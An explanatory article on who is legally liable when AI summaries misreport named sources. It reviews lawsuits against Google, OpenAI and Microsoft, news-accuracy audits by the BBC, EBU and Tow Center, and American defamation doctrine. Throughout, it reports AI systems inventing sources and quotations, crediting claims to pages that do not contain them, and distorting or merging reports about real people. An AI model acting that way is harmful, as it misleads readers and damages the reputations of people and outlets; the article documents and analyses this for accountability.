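# Legal liability for AI summaries that misreport named sources

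## What can go wrong when an AI system retells the news, and who is harmed?

Legal liability for AI summaries is the question of who is legally responsible when an AI system misreports a named source. An AI summary is text that an AI system writes to tell a user what one or more sources say, with or without links to them. These sources include newspapers, broadcasters, encyclopedias and court papers. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT produce summaries on request. Google shows them above its ordinary search results as AI Overviews, so many people read one without asking for it.

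Most of the relevant law is defamation law, which covers false statements of fact that are communicated to a third party and harm the subject's reputation. Much of it concerns repetition, because newspapers have always printed other people's allegations. An AI summary is also presented as repeating its source, but it may change what the source said, and readers usually cannot tell without opening the source.

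Suppose a local newspaper, the Harbor Gazette, reports that the state attorney general (the official who can sue businesses for cheating their customers) is reviewing complaints against a roofing firm. The article names the firm and includes its denial of wrongdoing. A homeowner with a leaking roof then searches for the firm's name and reads the AI summary at the top of the page. This example is invented, but it resembles a real case. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company with 200 employees, sued Google in March 2025 over a statement that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River for deceptive sales practices. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, Wolf River claims that customers ended their contracts after reading the statement.

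### How a source's name gets into the answer

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word from patterns in its training text. *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a client memo from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that a model without reliable information therefore fills the gap, sometimes with fabricated facts or sources. A model relying only on its training has no copy of the Gazette article to consult. If it writes "according to the Harbor Gazette", it does so because those words are a likely continuation of the text, as with the rest of its answer.

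In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT warned that it could not open the linked document, but it also described the document as accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling from the foundation, although nobody had accused him of that.

Commercial systems now commonly search before they write, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In outline, the system runs a search on the user's question, fetches some pages, and passes extracts to the language model with the question. The model then writes an answer, with names or links next to the sentences. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) quotes the 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues that introduced the method, which described models that "combine pre-trained parametric and non-parametric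 memory". Parametric memory is what the model learned in training, and non-parametric memory is the documents it can fetch. Retrieval adds documents without switching off the model's own memory, so a sentence in the finished answer may come from either.

Some AI systems cite sources as they write, and others add citations afterwards. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) warns that commercial products may write web addresses from memory instead of copying them from pages they visited. Even a genuine link can accompany a sentence that the linked page does not support, as *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) points out, and outsiders often cannot see how a company's software chose the page or placed the link. There is also no dependable automatic check yet. *Cited but Unused* (2026), a study of systems that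 misrepresent where their information came from, reports that its own detector is not accurate enough to deploy.

### Four kinds of error

An invented source is an article, interview or court paper that does not exist. The homeowner's summary might cite a Harbor Gazette investigation into the roofing firm's finances that no Gazette reporter wrote. The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in November 2024 and, by Quinn Emanuel's account, complains that ChatGPT credited it with an interview with a political figure that never took place. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google in Delaware over outputs that tied him to sexual assault and other crimes. Judge Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, noted his allegation that the "sources" behind those outputs were themselves fabricated. Google does not contend that the outputs are true.

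Misattribution is crediting a statement to a source that did not make it. In the simple case, someone else made the statement, as when the summary credits the Gazette's story to a national newspaper and the homeowner gives it more weight than a local paper's report would get. It is worse when the source is real and the link works, but the statement is nowhere in it. The author James Keene alleges that AI Overviews cited a Wikipedia page for the claim that he was serving a life sentence. According to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), the claim did not appear on that page.

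In a distortion, the system has the right source but changes its meaning. For example, the Gazette reports that the attorney general "is reviewing complaints", but the system writes that the attorney general "has sued". The law professor Eugene Volokh, who keeps a list of American suits over AI libel, separates such claims from the rest. In Reason's *Large Libel Models*, Volokh described the eighth and ninth suits as alleging "mischaracterization rather than outright hallucination".

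AI systems can also merge identities, combining facts about two people or two firms as if they were one. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine had joined his biography to that of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The output introduced the educator, then moved with the word "However" to the other man's eighteen-year sentence. Almost every statement was true of one man or the other. A Munich court similarly found that an AI Overview had mixed up two local publishers with other, dubious firms and had drawn connections that none of the linked pages contained, as Moody (2026) recounts in *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims*.

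The four kinds of error overlap, and a plaintiff may not know at first which one to allege. Wolf River says that the pages Google cited did not support the claim that the attorney general had sued the company. If one of those pages reported some lesser dealing between the two, the error was a distortion; if none did, it was a misattribution. The distinction matters for understanding how the system went wrong and what a developer could do about it, but it made no difference to Wolf River's customers.

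### True sources, false sources

In the examples so far, the source was right and the AI system was wrong. But newspapers also make mistakes, and an AI summary can repeat them accurately. A summary is faithful if its meaning matches its source, whether or not the source is true to the facts. The Gazette's article is true if the attorney general really is reviewing complaints against the roofing firm, even if every complaint later proves baseless. It is false if, for example, the attorney general is reviewing complaints about a different roofer and the Gazette's reporter took down the wrong name.

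| Harbor Gazette article | AI summary | What the homeowner reads | What the law has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: the review exists | Faithful | The attorney general is reviewing complaints against the firm, which denies wrongdoing | Nothing in defamation, since no statement is false |
| False: the review concerns another firm | Faithful | The attorney general is reviewing complaints against the firm, which denies wrongdoing | Whether the law protects an accurate repetition of somebody else's false report |
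| True: the review exists | Distorted | The attorney general has sued the firm for fraud | Who is liable for a new falsehood that the source did not contain |
| False: the review concerns another firm | Distorted | The attorney general has sued the firm for fraud | Who is liable for the new falsehood, and how much of the harm the Gazette had already done |

When an AI system accurately summarizes a false Gazette article about the roofing firm, the mistake is the Gazette's. The developer can argue that it correctly told the homeowner what a newspaper had printed. The roofing firm can answer that it still loses the customer, and that far more people may read the search page than the Gazette. Courts have heard both arguments for generations in disputes between publishers, and have developed several protections for people who repeat others' statements. It is unsettled whether any of these protections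 apply to AI systems.

A distorted summary of a true article raises none of those issues. The Gazette's story was accurate, and the AI system added the claim that the attorney general has sued, so a protection for accurate repetition does not cover it. The remaining questions are whether the developer is liable for the new statement and whether "sued" differs enough from "reviewing" to count as false.

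In the bottom row, both the article and the summary are wrong. The developer has no better claim to protection than in the row above, but the firm now has to separate the harm done by the newspaper article from the harm done by the search page, and the two may have reached some of the same customers. The table has no row for invented sources because there is nothing to compare the summary with. For legal purposes, an invented source most resembles a distorted summary of a true article, since in both cases the summary introduces the falsehood.

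### The people involved

The person or company described in an AI summary has the most to lose. Wolf River is suing for between $110 million and $210 million. In another suit, the musician Ashley MacIsaac alleges that an AI Overview linking him to criminal offences led to a concert being cancelled, according to Search Engine Journal.

The outlet named in a summary may be a defendant, alongside the developer or instead of it, if its article was false. But if the article was true and the summary distorted it, the outlet is also a victim. The roofing firm's owner will call the Gazette to complain about a sentence it never printed, and readers will think less of the paper. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal have brought trademark claims against AI companies, arguing that false attribution harms their brands. This can harm an outlet even when the person described is unharmed, as when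 a summary credits the outlet with a harmless statement it didn't make.

An erroneous summary can also harm the readers it misleads. A homeowner who turns down an honest roofer because of one and hires a worse roofer has lost something, but defamation law gives a claim only to the person whose reputation suffered. Readers could easily check a summary against its sources, but they seldom do. Google users are half as likely to click on links when the results include an AI summary, according to a Pew Research Center finding cited by Columbia Journalism Review. A reader who repeats the error may also be sued. Haynes Boone imagines a reporter who asks a chatbot about a college football player, receives the arrest record of another player with the same name, and prints it unchecked. The misidentified player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the AI company.

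The developer builds the search, trains or licenses the model and decides where the links go. Its employees do not read individual answers before users do. In December, before MacIsaac sued, a Google spokesperson said that AI Overviews are "dynamic and frequently changing" and that the company uses cases of misinterpreted web content to improve its systems. That may well be so, but later improvements do not help a performer whose concert has already been cancelled.

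### What a defamation claim requires

Each American state has its own defamation law, within limits set by the US Constitution, but the core varies little. A Rhode Island opinion on the legal database Justia takes its list from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law. In plain words, the plaintiff must show:

1. a false and damaging statement about the plaintiff;
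2. communication of that statement to at least one other person, with no privilege (a legal permission to make the statement despite the harm) to excuse it;
3. fault on the part of whoever published it, amounting at least to negligence;
4. harm, except for some kinds of statement that the law treats as harmful in themselves.

Lawyers call the second element publication, though the statement need not appear in print. A single reader is enough, so a chatbot's answer to one user can qualify if the law treats the developer as the speaker. Falsity is often easy to prove in AI cases, but the plaintiff usually still has to prove it. The Digital Media Law Project, a guide for online publishers, explains that public figures must prove falsity, as must anyone suing over a matter of public concern, but that in many states the defendant must prove truth if the matter is purely private. The American Law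 Institute, which publishes the Restatement, approved a new draft of these basic rules, including those on fault, at its 2026 meeting.

The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person must usually prove at least negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. A public official or public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite its name, actual malice does not require spite. Merely failing to investigate is not enough to show recklessness, which requires clear and convincing evidence that the publisher seriously doubted the story and ran it anyway.

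The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished private plaintiffs from public ones in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a youth killed by a policeman. A magazine of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, called him a "Communist-fronter" and implied that he had a criminal record. The Court held that Gertz was a private person and did not have to prove actual malice. It reasoned that private people have less access to the press to answer a lie and, more importantly, have not sought out public attention and the scrutiny that comes with it. States may therefore choose their own standard for private plaintiffs, provided they do not impose liability without fault. A private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover only for actual injury, and must prove actual malice to win punitive damages or damages that the law presumes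 without evidence of loss.

People can also be public figures for one controversy and private for everything else. The Georgia court that heard Walters's case put him in this category because he was a prominent radio commentator. The roofing firm would probably count as private unless it had campaigned publicly over the complaints. As a private party, it could win by proving negligence and lost contracts. Either standard is hard to apply when software wrote the sentence. Quinn Emanuel considers it implausible that a language model "knew" its next word was false, so a court would have to examine what people at the company had learned about the error before the homeowner searched, and what precautions they had taken against it.

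## How often do AI answers misstate or invent what a source reported?

Whether a developer took reasonable care depends partly on how often its product makes errors and what the developer knew about them. Since early 2025, broadcasters, journalism researchers and an AI startup have published error rates ranging from 9% for one product to 94% for another. Much of that spread comes from differences in what each team asked and what it counted as an error.

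### Chatbots answering questions about the news

In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity 100 questions about the news. BBC journalists graded the answers on seven criteria (Price, 2025, *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news*). They found significant problems in 51% of the answers. The share ranged from just above 40% for Perplexity to more than 60% for Gemini (Tobitt, 2025, *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*).

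A "significant problem" could be a lack of context rather than a misreported source. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* gives two narrower figures. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced a factual error. Of the quotations that the chatbots attributed to BBC articles, 13% either differed from the article's wording or did not appear in it.

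The BBC repeated the exercise on a larger scale with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. For their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the same four chatbots, in 14 languages, between May 24 and June 10, 2025. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. A total of 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They counted an inaccuracy as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

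The journalists judged that 45% of answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers. This category covers claims that the cited page did not support, attributions that nobody could verify, and answers with no link to any particular page. Significant inaccuracies affected 20% of answers, with little difference between the chatbots. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. This figure is not directly comparable with the BBC's earlier 13%, which was a share of quotations rather than answers, because one answer may contain several quotations.

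| Chatbot | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem | Significant quotation error, among answers with quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% |

Gemini raises the average rate of sourcing problems from 18% to 31%, based on the published counts. Graders noted incorrect or uncheckable credits in 54% of its answers, typically a phrase such as "according to" the broadcaster with a link to another outlet or no link at all. No other chatbot exceeded 4%. The test may have encouraged this by asking for a broadcaster's sources. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without using its articles. Someone who asks a question without that request might see fewer such credits.

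The AI answers both altered and invented quotations. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". In the BBC article, she said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". The answer also contained quotations attributed to the union and the city council that the BBC could not find in the cited sources or anywhere else.

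Another example is closer to the concerns of defamation law. Peter Sullivan spent more than 38 years in a British prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. According to ChatGPT's answer, Merseyside Police reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was under way. The source was real and correct, but the wrong timing made the police look worse. The BBC's grader called the answer "materially unfair to Merseyside Police".

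The study's closest measure of that kind of distortion is lower than its headline figure. Of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% significantly misstated or misquoted it.

Journalists made these judgments about how chatbots treated their own employers, and the EBU is campaigning for more control over how AI companies use its members' work. Graders may also have differed in strictness, since the share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another. However, project teams checked every significant problem for evidence, and some features of the test made it easier for the chatbots. The broadcasters lifted the technical blocks that normally keep AI systems off their sites. They also had to set the questions well in advance, which excluded much of the breaking news that chatbots handle badly.

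In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The first round covered 362 answers and the second 237, and the first used paid versions of some products, so the comparison is better evidence that the answers improved than of how much they improved.

Grading by journalists is slow, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still used the October 2025 figures in July 2026, when the EBU called for AI companies to be accountable for the accuracy of AI-generated news. Jordaan (2026) reviewed three later audits in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* and concluded that chatbots can get the facts right while failing on context and judgment.

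### Finding the right article

In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested a narrower question, whether AI search tools can identify the source of a news excerpt. The Columbia Journalism Review published the results in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. Researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave eight tools an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results. They graded each response by hand, checking whether it had the right article, publisher and address.

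The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity did best, with 37% wrong, and xAI's Grok 3 did worst, with 94%. DeepSeek's tool credited the excerpt to the wrong source in 115 of 200 queries. Grok 3's answers to its 200 queries included 154 links that led to error pages. The premium versions of Perplexity and Grok identified more excerpts correctly than the free versions but also gave more wrong answers.

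A licensing deal between the publisher and the AI company did not guarantee a correct citation. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner has a partnership with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten excerpts and gave no web address for that one.

Each tool already had the text, so the test measures misattribution and invented links separately from summarizing errors. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter either problem. Few people paste in a paragraph and ask who published it, and a response with the right publisher and a broken link could count as partially incorrect. The researchers also ran each query only once, and they expected a second run to produce different answers.

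### Google's AI Overviews

The EBU and BBC left AI Overviews out of their study because Google often did not show one for questions about current news. The main test of that product therefore used general knowledge questions. Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, ran it at the request of The New York Times. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built to test language models. Oumi's software typed them into Google and saved the overviews and the pages they cited. Oumi then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge whether each overview contained the right answer, and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge whether the cited text supported each claim.

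Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, according to Chandler's *Google AI Overviews* (2026), which leaves 9% wrong. But the share of correct answers that their linked sources did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%, as The Decoder reported. With Gemini 3, 39% of all overviews were both correct and fully supported, and about a third of individual claims had no support in the cited text.

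The 9% figure measures how often Google's overviews gave a wrong answer, not how often they misreported a source. Oumi compared each overview with the true answer, so a faithful summary of a mistaken web page counted as wrong, and a correct answer counted as right even if the page it cited didn't support it.

The figures on support are more relevant to misreporting, but they probably overstate the problem. One unsupported claim was enough to fail a whole overview. Oumi also checked only the page fragments that Google's links pointed to, so it could have missed support elsewhere on the page or in a document that Google used but did not list. An unsupported claim may also be true and harmless.

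AI models did the grading, and Oumi checked small samples of it by hand. Oumi has a commercial interest in showing that AI answers need checking. In one sample of 25 accurate overviews, its staff found that the model checking for support rarely erred. Google said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA does not resemble what people search for and that some of its official answers are wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on Google's own corrected version of the questions. That is a fair reply to the second objection, but it does not address the first.

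*AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports on a newer test of how AI systems handle unreliable sources. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news online, wrote queries based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. A system can fail this test while accurately reporting the page it cites.

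### False headlines under the BBC's name

Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhones and other devices, made errors in a much simpler task, condensing the notifications that news apps send to users. One summary with the BBC's logo falsely told some users that Luigi Mangione, who was awaiting trial over the killing of UnitedHealthcare chief executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Other false alerts with the BBC logo said that Luke Littler had won a world darts final before it was played and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, as Advanced Television reported in *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025). Apple's summaries also misstated Sky News headlines, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*.

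After the BBC complained, Apple turned off the summaries for all news and entertainment apps in January 2025. For other apps, it italicized the summaries, added a warning that they might contain mistakes, and let users turn them off from the lock screen, according to The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface*. News summaries returned that July in a test version of iOS 26. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes the red text beside the setting: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines." 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* confirms that the finished version kept the feature.

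The Apple episode does not provide an error rate, but it shows that software can misreport a source even when it does not have to search the web or choose among sources. Apple's software had only a few words to shorten, yet it produced false statements about living people under a broadcaster's logo. Apple's later warning makes it hard to argue that the company was unaware of the risk.

### Do readers open the source?

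An error does less damage if readers check it against the source, but they rarely click the links in AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* drew on the browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and 18% of those searches produced an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of their visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

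Google called Pew's methodology flawed and its set of searches unrepresentative, according to PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The criticism has some merit. Summaries appear more often for long searches and for questions, and someone who asks a simple question may not have planned to click on anything. Pew also had to rerun the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, and the results may have changed by then. These points weaken the claim that summaries cause people to click less, but they matter less for the 1% figure, which involves no comparison with other searches.

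Chatbot users report checking more often. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, July 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. People may overstate how often they do this, and those who click a link may not check the claim against it. The journalists in the EBU and BBC study sometimes needed several hours to verify a single answer.

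In separate BBC research that the EBU and BBC cite, 42% of British adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

### From error rates to possible lawsuits

Google handles about 5 trillion searches a year. If every search produced a summary and 10% of the summaries were wrong, Google would produce 500 billion wrong summaries a year, or about 16,000 a second.

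Chandler assumed that half of searches produce a summary and used the measured error rate of 9%, which gives about 616 million wrong summaries a day, or 7,100 a second. In Pew's data, only 18% of searches produced a summary. Using that share lowers the estimate to about 2,600 a second, or 81 billion a year. Pew's data covers only American users in March 2025, so the share may be out of date.

The 9% is doubtful as a rate for everyday searches because SimpleQA's questions are meant to be hard, and difficulty makes a large difference. In the EBU and BBC study, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war.

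Most wrong answers also defame nobody, such as an out-of-date death toll for an earthquake or an answer naming the late Pope Francis as the current pope. None of these studies counted how many errors were defamatory. If one wrong summary in a million were defamatory, 81 billion wrong summaries a year would include 81,000 defamatory ones, or 81 if the rate were one in a billion. There could be fewer disputes than defamatory summaries, since Google may show the same false sentence to everyone who looks up a particular roofing firm.

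These studies also did not test searches for the names of private people or small businesses, which is how a customer would have come across the statement about Wolf River. The broadcasters asked about world news, which they had all covered. Error rates could well be higher for searches about a local firm, which may have only a handful of pages written about it.

The products also change quickly. By the time the EBU and BBC published their results in October 2025, ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and Google replaced the model behind AI Overviews between Oumi's two rounds. A plaintiff who wants to use an error rate as evidence of negligence would need one for the version that generated the offending sentence, measured on similar searches.

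## When is someone who repeats another's report liable for it?

Suppose the Harbor Gazette's article is false because its reporter took down the wrong roofer's name. A local radio station then tells listeners that, according to the Harbor Gazette, the attorney general is reviewing complaints against the firm. The station has described the article accurately. Whether the firm can successfully sue the station depends on law that judges and legislators made for people and newspapers, before anyone thought of applying it to software.

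### Why naming the source is not a defence

The station's statement is literally true, because the Gazette did report it, but that is not a defense under the republication rule. A handout from Yale Law Tech (2021) reproduces the rule from section 578 of the Restatement, which makes a person who repeats a defamatory statement liable "as if he had originally published it". A court therefore disregards the words "according to the Harbor Gazette" and considers whether the attorney general was reviewing complaints against this firm.

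Courts usually explain the rule by saying that the repeater adopts the statement. In *Lee v. Dong-a Ilbo* (1988), a federal appeals court called this a legal fiction, which seems right, because people often repeat things they do not believe. The harm that repetition causes is a better justification. A customer who hears the accusation on the radio may drop the firm even if the station credits a newspaper, and the repetition can do more damage than the original. In *Roberts v Gable* (2007), the English Court of Appeal quoted a 1960 decision in a New Zealand case, in which the judges thought that a spoken slander would have done almost no damage if a newspaper had not published it.

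Someone who repeats an accusation can still be liable even if they express doubt about it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Is Accurately Repeating a Defamatory Allegation Itself Defamatory?*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, cites *Martin v. Wilson Publishing Co.*, a 1985 Rhode Island case. A newspaper had reported a rumor that a local developer was behind some fires, but added that some residents "stretch available facts" and that fire officials blamed local kids. The court held that the report could still be defamatory.

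But a repeater who is liable like the original publisher also has the original publisher's defences. An American plaintiff still has to prove fault, so the roofing firm would usually have to show that the station was negligent in trusting the Gazette. A station with no reason to doubt a normally careful newspaper might well win on that ground alone. Special protections for repeaters matter most when a jury could find fault, for example if the firm's owner had telephoned the station with proof of the mistake an hour before the broadcast.

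The law also protects private conversation more than public statements. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, Section 602 of the Restatement protects someone who passes on a rumor when doing so is reasonable, given the relationship between the two people, the importance of what is at stake and the likely harm. A father may tell his daughter of a rumor that her fiancé is an embezzler, even if he thinks the rumor is false, as long as he presents it as a rumor and not as a fact. A radio station broadcasting to a whole county would have trouble qualifying for that protection.

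### Bookshops and newsstands

A newsstand that sells the Gazette also helps spread the false story, but section 581 of the Restatement sets a more lenient standard for it. Someone who "only delivers or transmits" defamatory material that another person published is liable only if he "knows or has reason to know of its defamatory character". Bookshops and libraries are the other usual examples.

Section 12 defines "reason to know" as having information from which a reasonably intelligent person would infer the fact, or would act on the assumption that it was true. The test depends on what the newsstand's owner has already learned, so he does not have to read every newspaper on the rack or telephone the attorney general. But if the roofing firm's lawyer sends him proof that the article names the wrong company, he has reason to know, and he risks liability for every further copy he sells.

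The distinction is practical. A bookseller did not choose the words in the books and could not check them all while running the shop. If booksellers were liable for every libel on their shelves, they would stock only what they had time to read. The radio station's position is different because its staff selected one story, wrote a sentence about it and read that sentence out. Distributor liability now matters less online because courts have read Section 230 as barring it for material that someone else provided.

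### Reports of official proceedings

The fair report privilege is the oldest and most secure of the press's exceptions to the republication rule. It protects fair accounts of events such as trials and council meetings, where witnesses sometimes lie and politicians make wild accusations. Without it, newspapers could hardly cover trials, because they could be liable for repeating false testimony.

Section 611 of the Restatement, which Justice Castille quoted in a separate opinion in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Norton v. Glenn* (2004), applies the privilege to reports of an official action or proceeding, and of public meetings that deal with a matter of public concern. The report must be "accurate and complete or a fair abridgement of the occurrence reported". An earlier edition of the Restatement also withheld the privilege from anyone who published solely to harm the person described.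 The 1977 edition dropped that condition, but Pennsylvania's courts have continued to apply it.

States differ on what counts as official and on how strong the protection is. Pennsylvania's privilege covers court records, open meetings and government press releases, including police releases, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Pennsylvania Defamation Law*. In many states the privilege is absolute, so it protects even a reporter who knows that a witness is probably lying. Courts still apply the privilege regularly. In early 2026, a federal court in Tennessee relied on it to dismiss a suit by a participant in the January 6 events against the broadcaster Tegna and its Knoxville station, according to the Media Law Resource Center's *Fair Report Other Privileges*. The court also found the reporting substantially true.

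The leading case on crediting the source is the D.C. Circuit's *Dameron v. Washington Magazine, Inc.* (1985). Merle Dameron was the only air traffic controller on duty at Dulles airport when a TWA jet crashed into Mount Weather in Virginia in 1974 and killed 92 people. Eight years later, The Washingtonian magazine ran an article about a different crash, with a sidebar on the safety of National Airport. The sidebar stated that controllers had been "assigned partial blame in a few accidents", including the one at Mount Weather. It did not name Dameron, but press coverage in 1974 had.

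The magazine's researcher had one source for this, the accident report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air crashes. He summarized it as identifying "air control failures" as a cause or contributing factor. The writer reworded this as blame, apparently thinking he was only improving the style. Dameron sued, saying nobody had ever found him at fault. The trial judge dismissed the case because the magazine had drawn on an official report.

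The appeals court disagreed about the privilege. Neither the sentence nor the sidebar around it mentioned the NTSB, so readers would have taken the statement for an accepted historical fact or the writer's own conclusion. The privilege applies only if readers can tell, from an explicit credit or from the context, that a passage draws on an official source. The researcher had used one, but that was not enough. The judges reasoned that the privilege exists because the public needs to know what its government is doing and saying, and that readers learn nothing about their government from an uncredited sentence. If the magazine had credited the NTSB, readers could have weighed the statement as one agency's view.

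Dameron still lost, because the court held that he had involuntarily become a public figure for the limited purpose of discussing the crash, and he had not alleged actual malice. The court therefore never decided whether "blame" was a fair summary of what the NTSB had written.

Crediting the source therefore gives the station no protection when the source is the Gazette, but it is a condition of protection when the source is a government agency. The credit must also apply to the disputed passage. The D.C. Circuit (2010) considered an article about a man named Shipkovitz, against whom Arlington County had taken action. The court said the parts describing his condominium might have qualified for the privilege, but those on his work history and on research linking hoarding to mental illness did not, because the county's action had not concerned either subject.

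Accuracy is the other main condition. In *Dameron* the court quoted an older ruling that a report loses protection if it is so "garbled or fragmentary" that it makes a false accusation a full account would not have made. Small errors do not forfeit the privilege, and a separate body of law covers how large an error must be to do so.

These rules give the radio station little protection. The Gazette is a private business, so its article is not an official action. The attorney general's review may be one, but a report that names the wrong firm does not describe that review accurately. The answer could change if the mistake had started in the attorney general's press release. In a state that treats such releases as official, the firm would have no claim against the station for repeating the wrong name if the station properly credited the release, even though the firm's customers would hear the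 same false statement.

### Accusations that are news in themselves

Many newsworthy accusations come from outside government. In the 1970s a federal court created a privilege for repeating some of them, and courts have disagreed about it since.

The case was the Second Circuit's *Edwards v. National Audubon Society, Inc.* (1977). The National Audubon Society, a conservation group, opposed the insecticide DDT because of its effect on birds. Scientists who defended DDT pointed out that the society's own annual Christmas Bird Count kept rising. In a 1972 foreword, Robert Arbib, who edited the society's journal, responded by explaining that the count had risen because there were more birdwatchers. He wrote that any "scientist" who said otherwise was "being paid to lie" or was parroting something he knew little about.

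Arbib had nobody in particular in mind. John Devlin, a nature reporter at The New York Times, called and pressed him for names. Arbib asked a colleague, Roland Clement, who had a list of scientists he thought had misused the data. By Arbib's account, Clement stressed that he could not call any of them a paid liar, and Arbib passed this warning on. Devlin denied hearing it. He tried to reach all five scientists on the list, spoke to three, and published the accusation with their angry denials. Three of the five sued, and a jury awarded them a total of $61,000.

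The Second Circuit threw out the verdict. It held that the First Amendment protects accurate and disinterested reporting when "a responsible, prominent organization" makes serious charges against a public figure, whatever the reporter privately thinks of the charges. Chief Judge Kaufman wrote, "What is newsworthy about such accusations is that they were made." The report need not be literally accurate if the journalist reasonably and in good faith believes that it conveys the charges correctly. A publisher who endorses the charges, or deliberately distorts them to mount an attack of his own, loses the privilege and becomes responsible for them.

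This goes further than the actual malice rule, under which a newspaper can be liable for printing an accusation against a public figure while seriously doubting it. Under *Edwards*, the doubt makes no difference. Kaufman also found no evidence that the Times had doubted the accusation, so the newspaper would have won under the actual malice rule too. Some courts have therefore treated the new privilege as a nonbinding side remark.

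*Norton v. Glenn* shows the disagreement most clearly. In 1995 William Glenn, a borough councilman in Pennsylvania, claimed that the council president, James Norton, and the mayor, Alan Wolfe, were gay, and strongly implied that they were child molesters. He also accused Norton of grabbing him sexually. A local newspaper reported the claims and Norton's reply that he felt sad for Glenn and hoped he would get help. Norton and Wolfe sued both Glenn and the newspaper. The trial judge accepted the neutral reportage defense and excluded evidence about whether the newspaper had believed the story. The jury ordered Glenn to pay each man $17,500 but cleared the newspaper, finding that the article had conveyed the gist of Glenn's statements without endorsing them.

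The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the trial judge was wrong to apply the privilege, so the newspaper faced a new trial. Chief Justice Cappy reasoned that the US Supreme Court had already balanced free speech against reputation when it adopted the actual malice rule, and that it had never excused a publisher who acted with actual malice. *Edwards* relied on a 1971 decision in favor of Time magazine, but the magazine won that case because the plaintiff could not prove actual malice, not because it was a neutral messenger. Cappy also noted that Pennsylvania's constitution protects reputation as well as free expression.

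Justice Castille agreed with the result but regretted it. Glenn was still in office, and voters could learn what his outburst revealed about him only if the newspaper printed what he had said. Castille feared that without a privilege, editors would tone down such reports until readers could no longer tell how reckless the accusations were. But he thought a change of this size should come from the US Supreme Court, which had declined to address the question in 1989 because the parties had not raised it. The newspaper later settled with Norton and Wolfe for an undisclosed sum.

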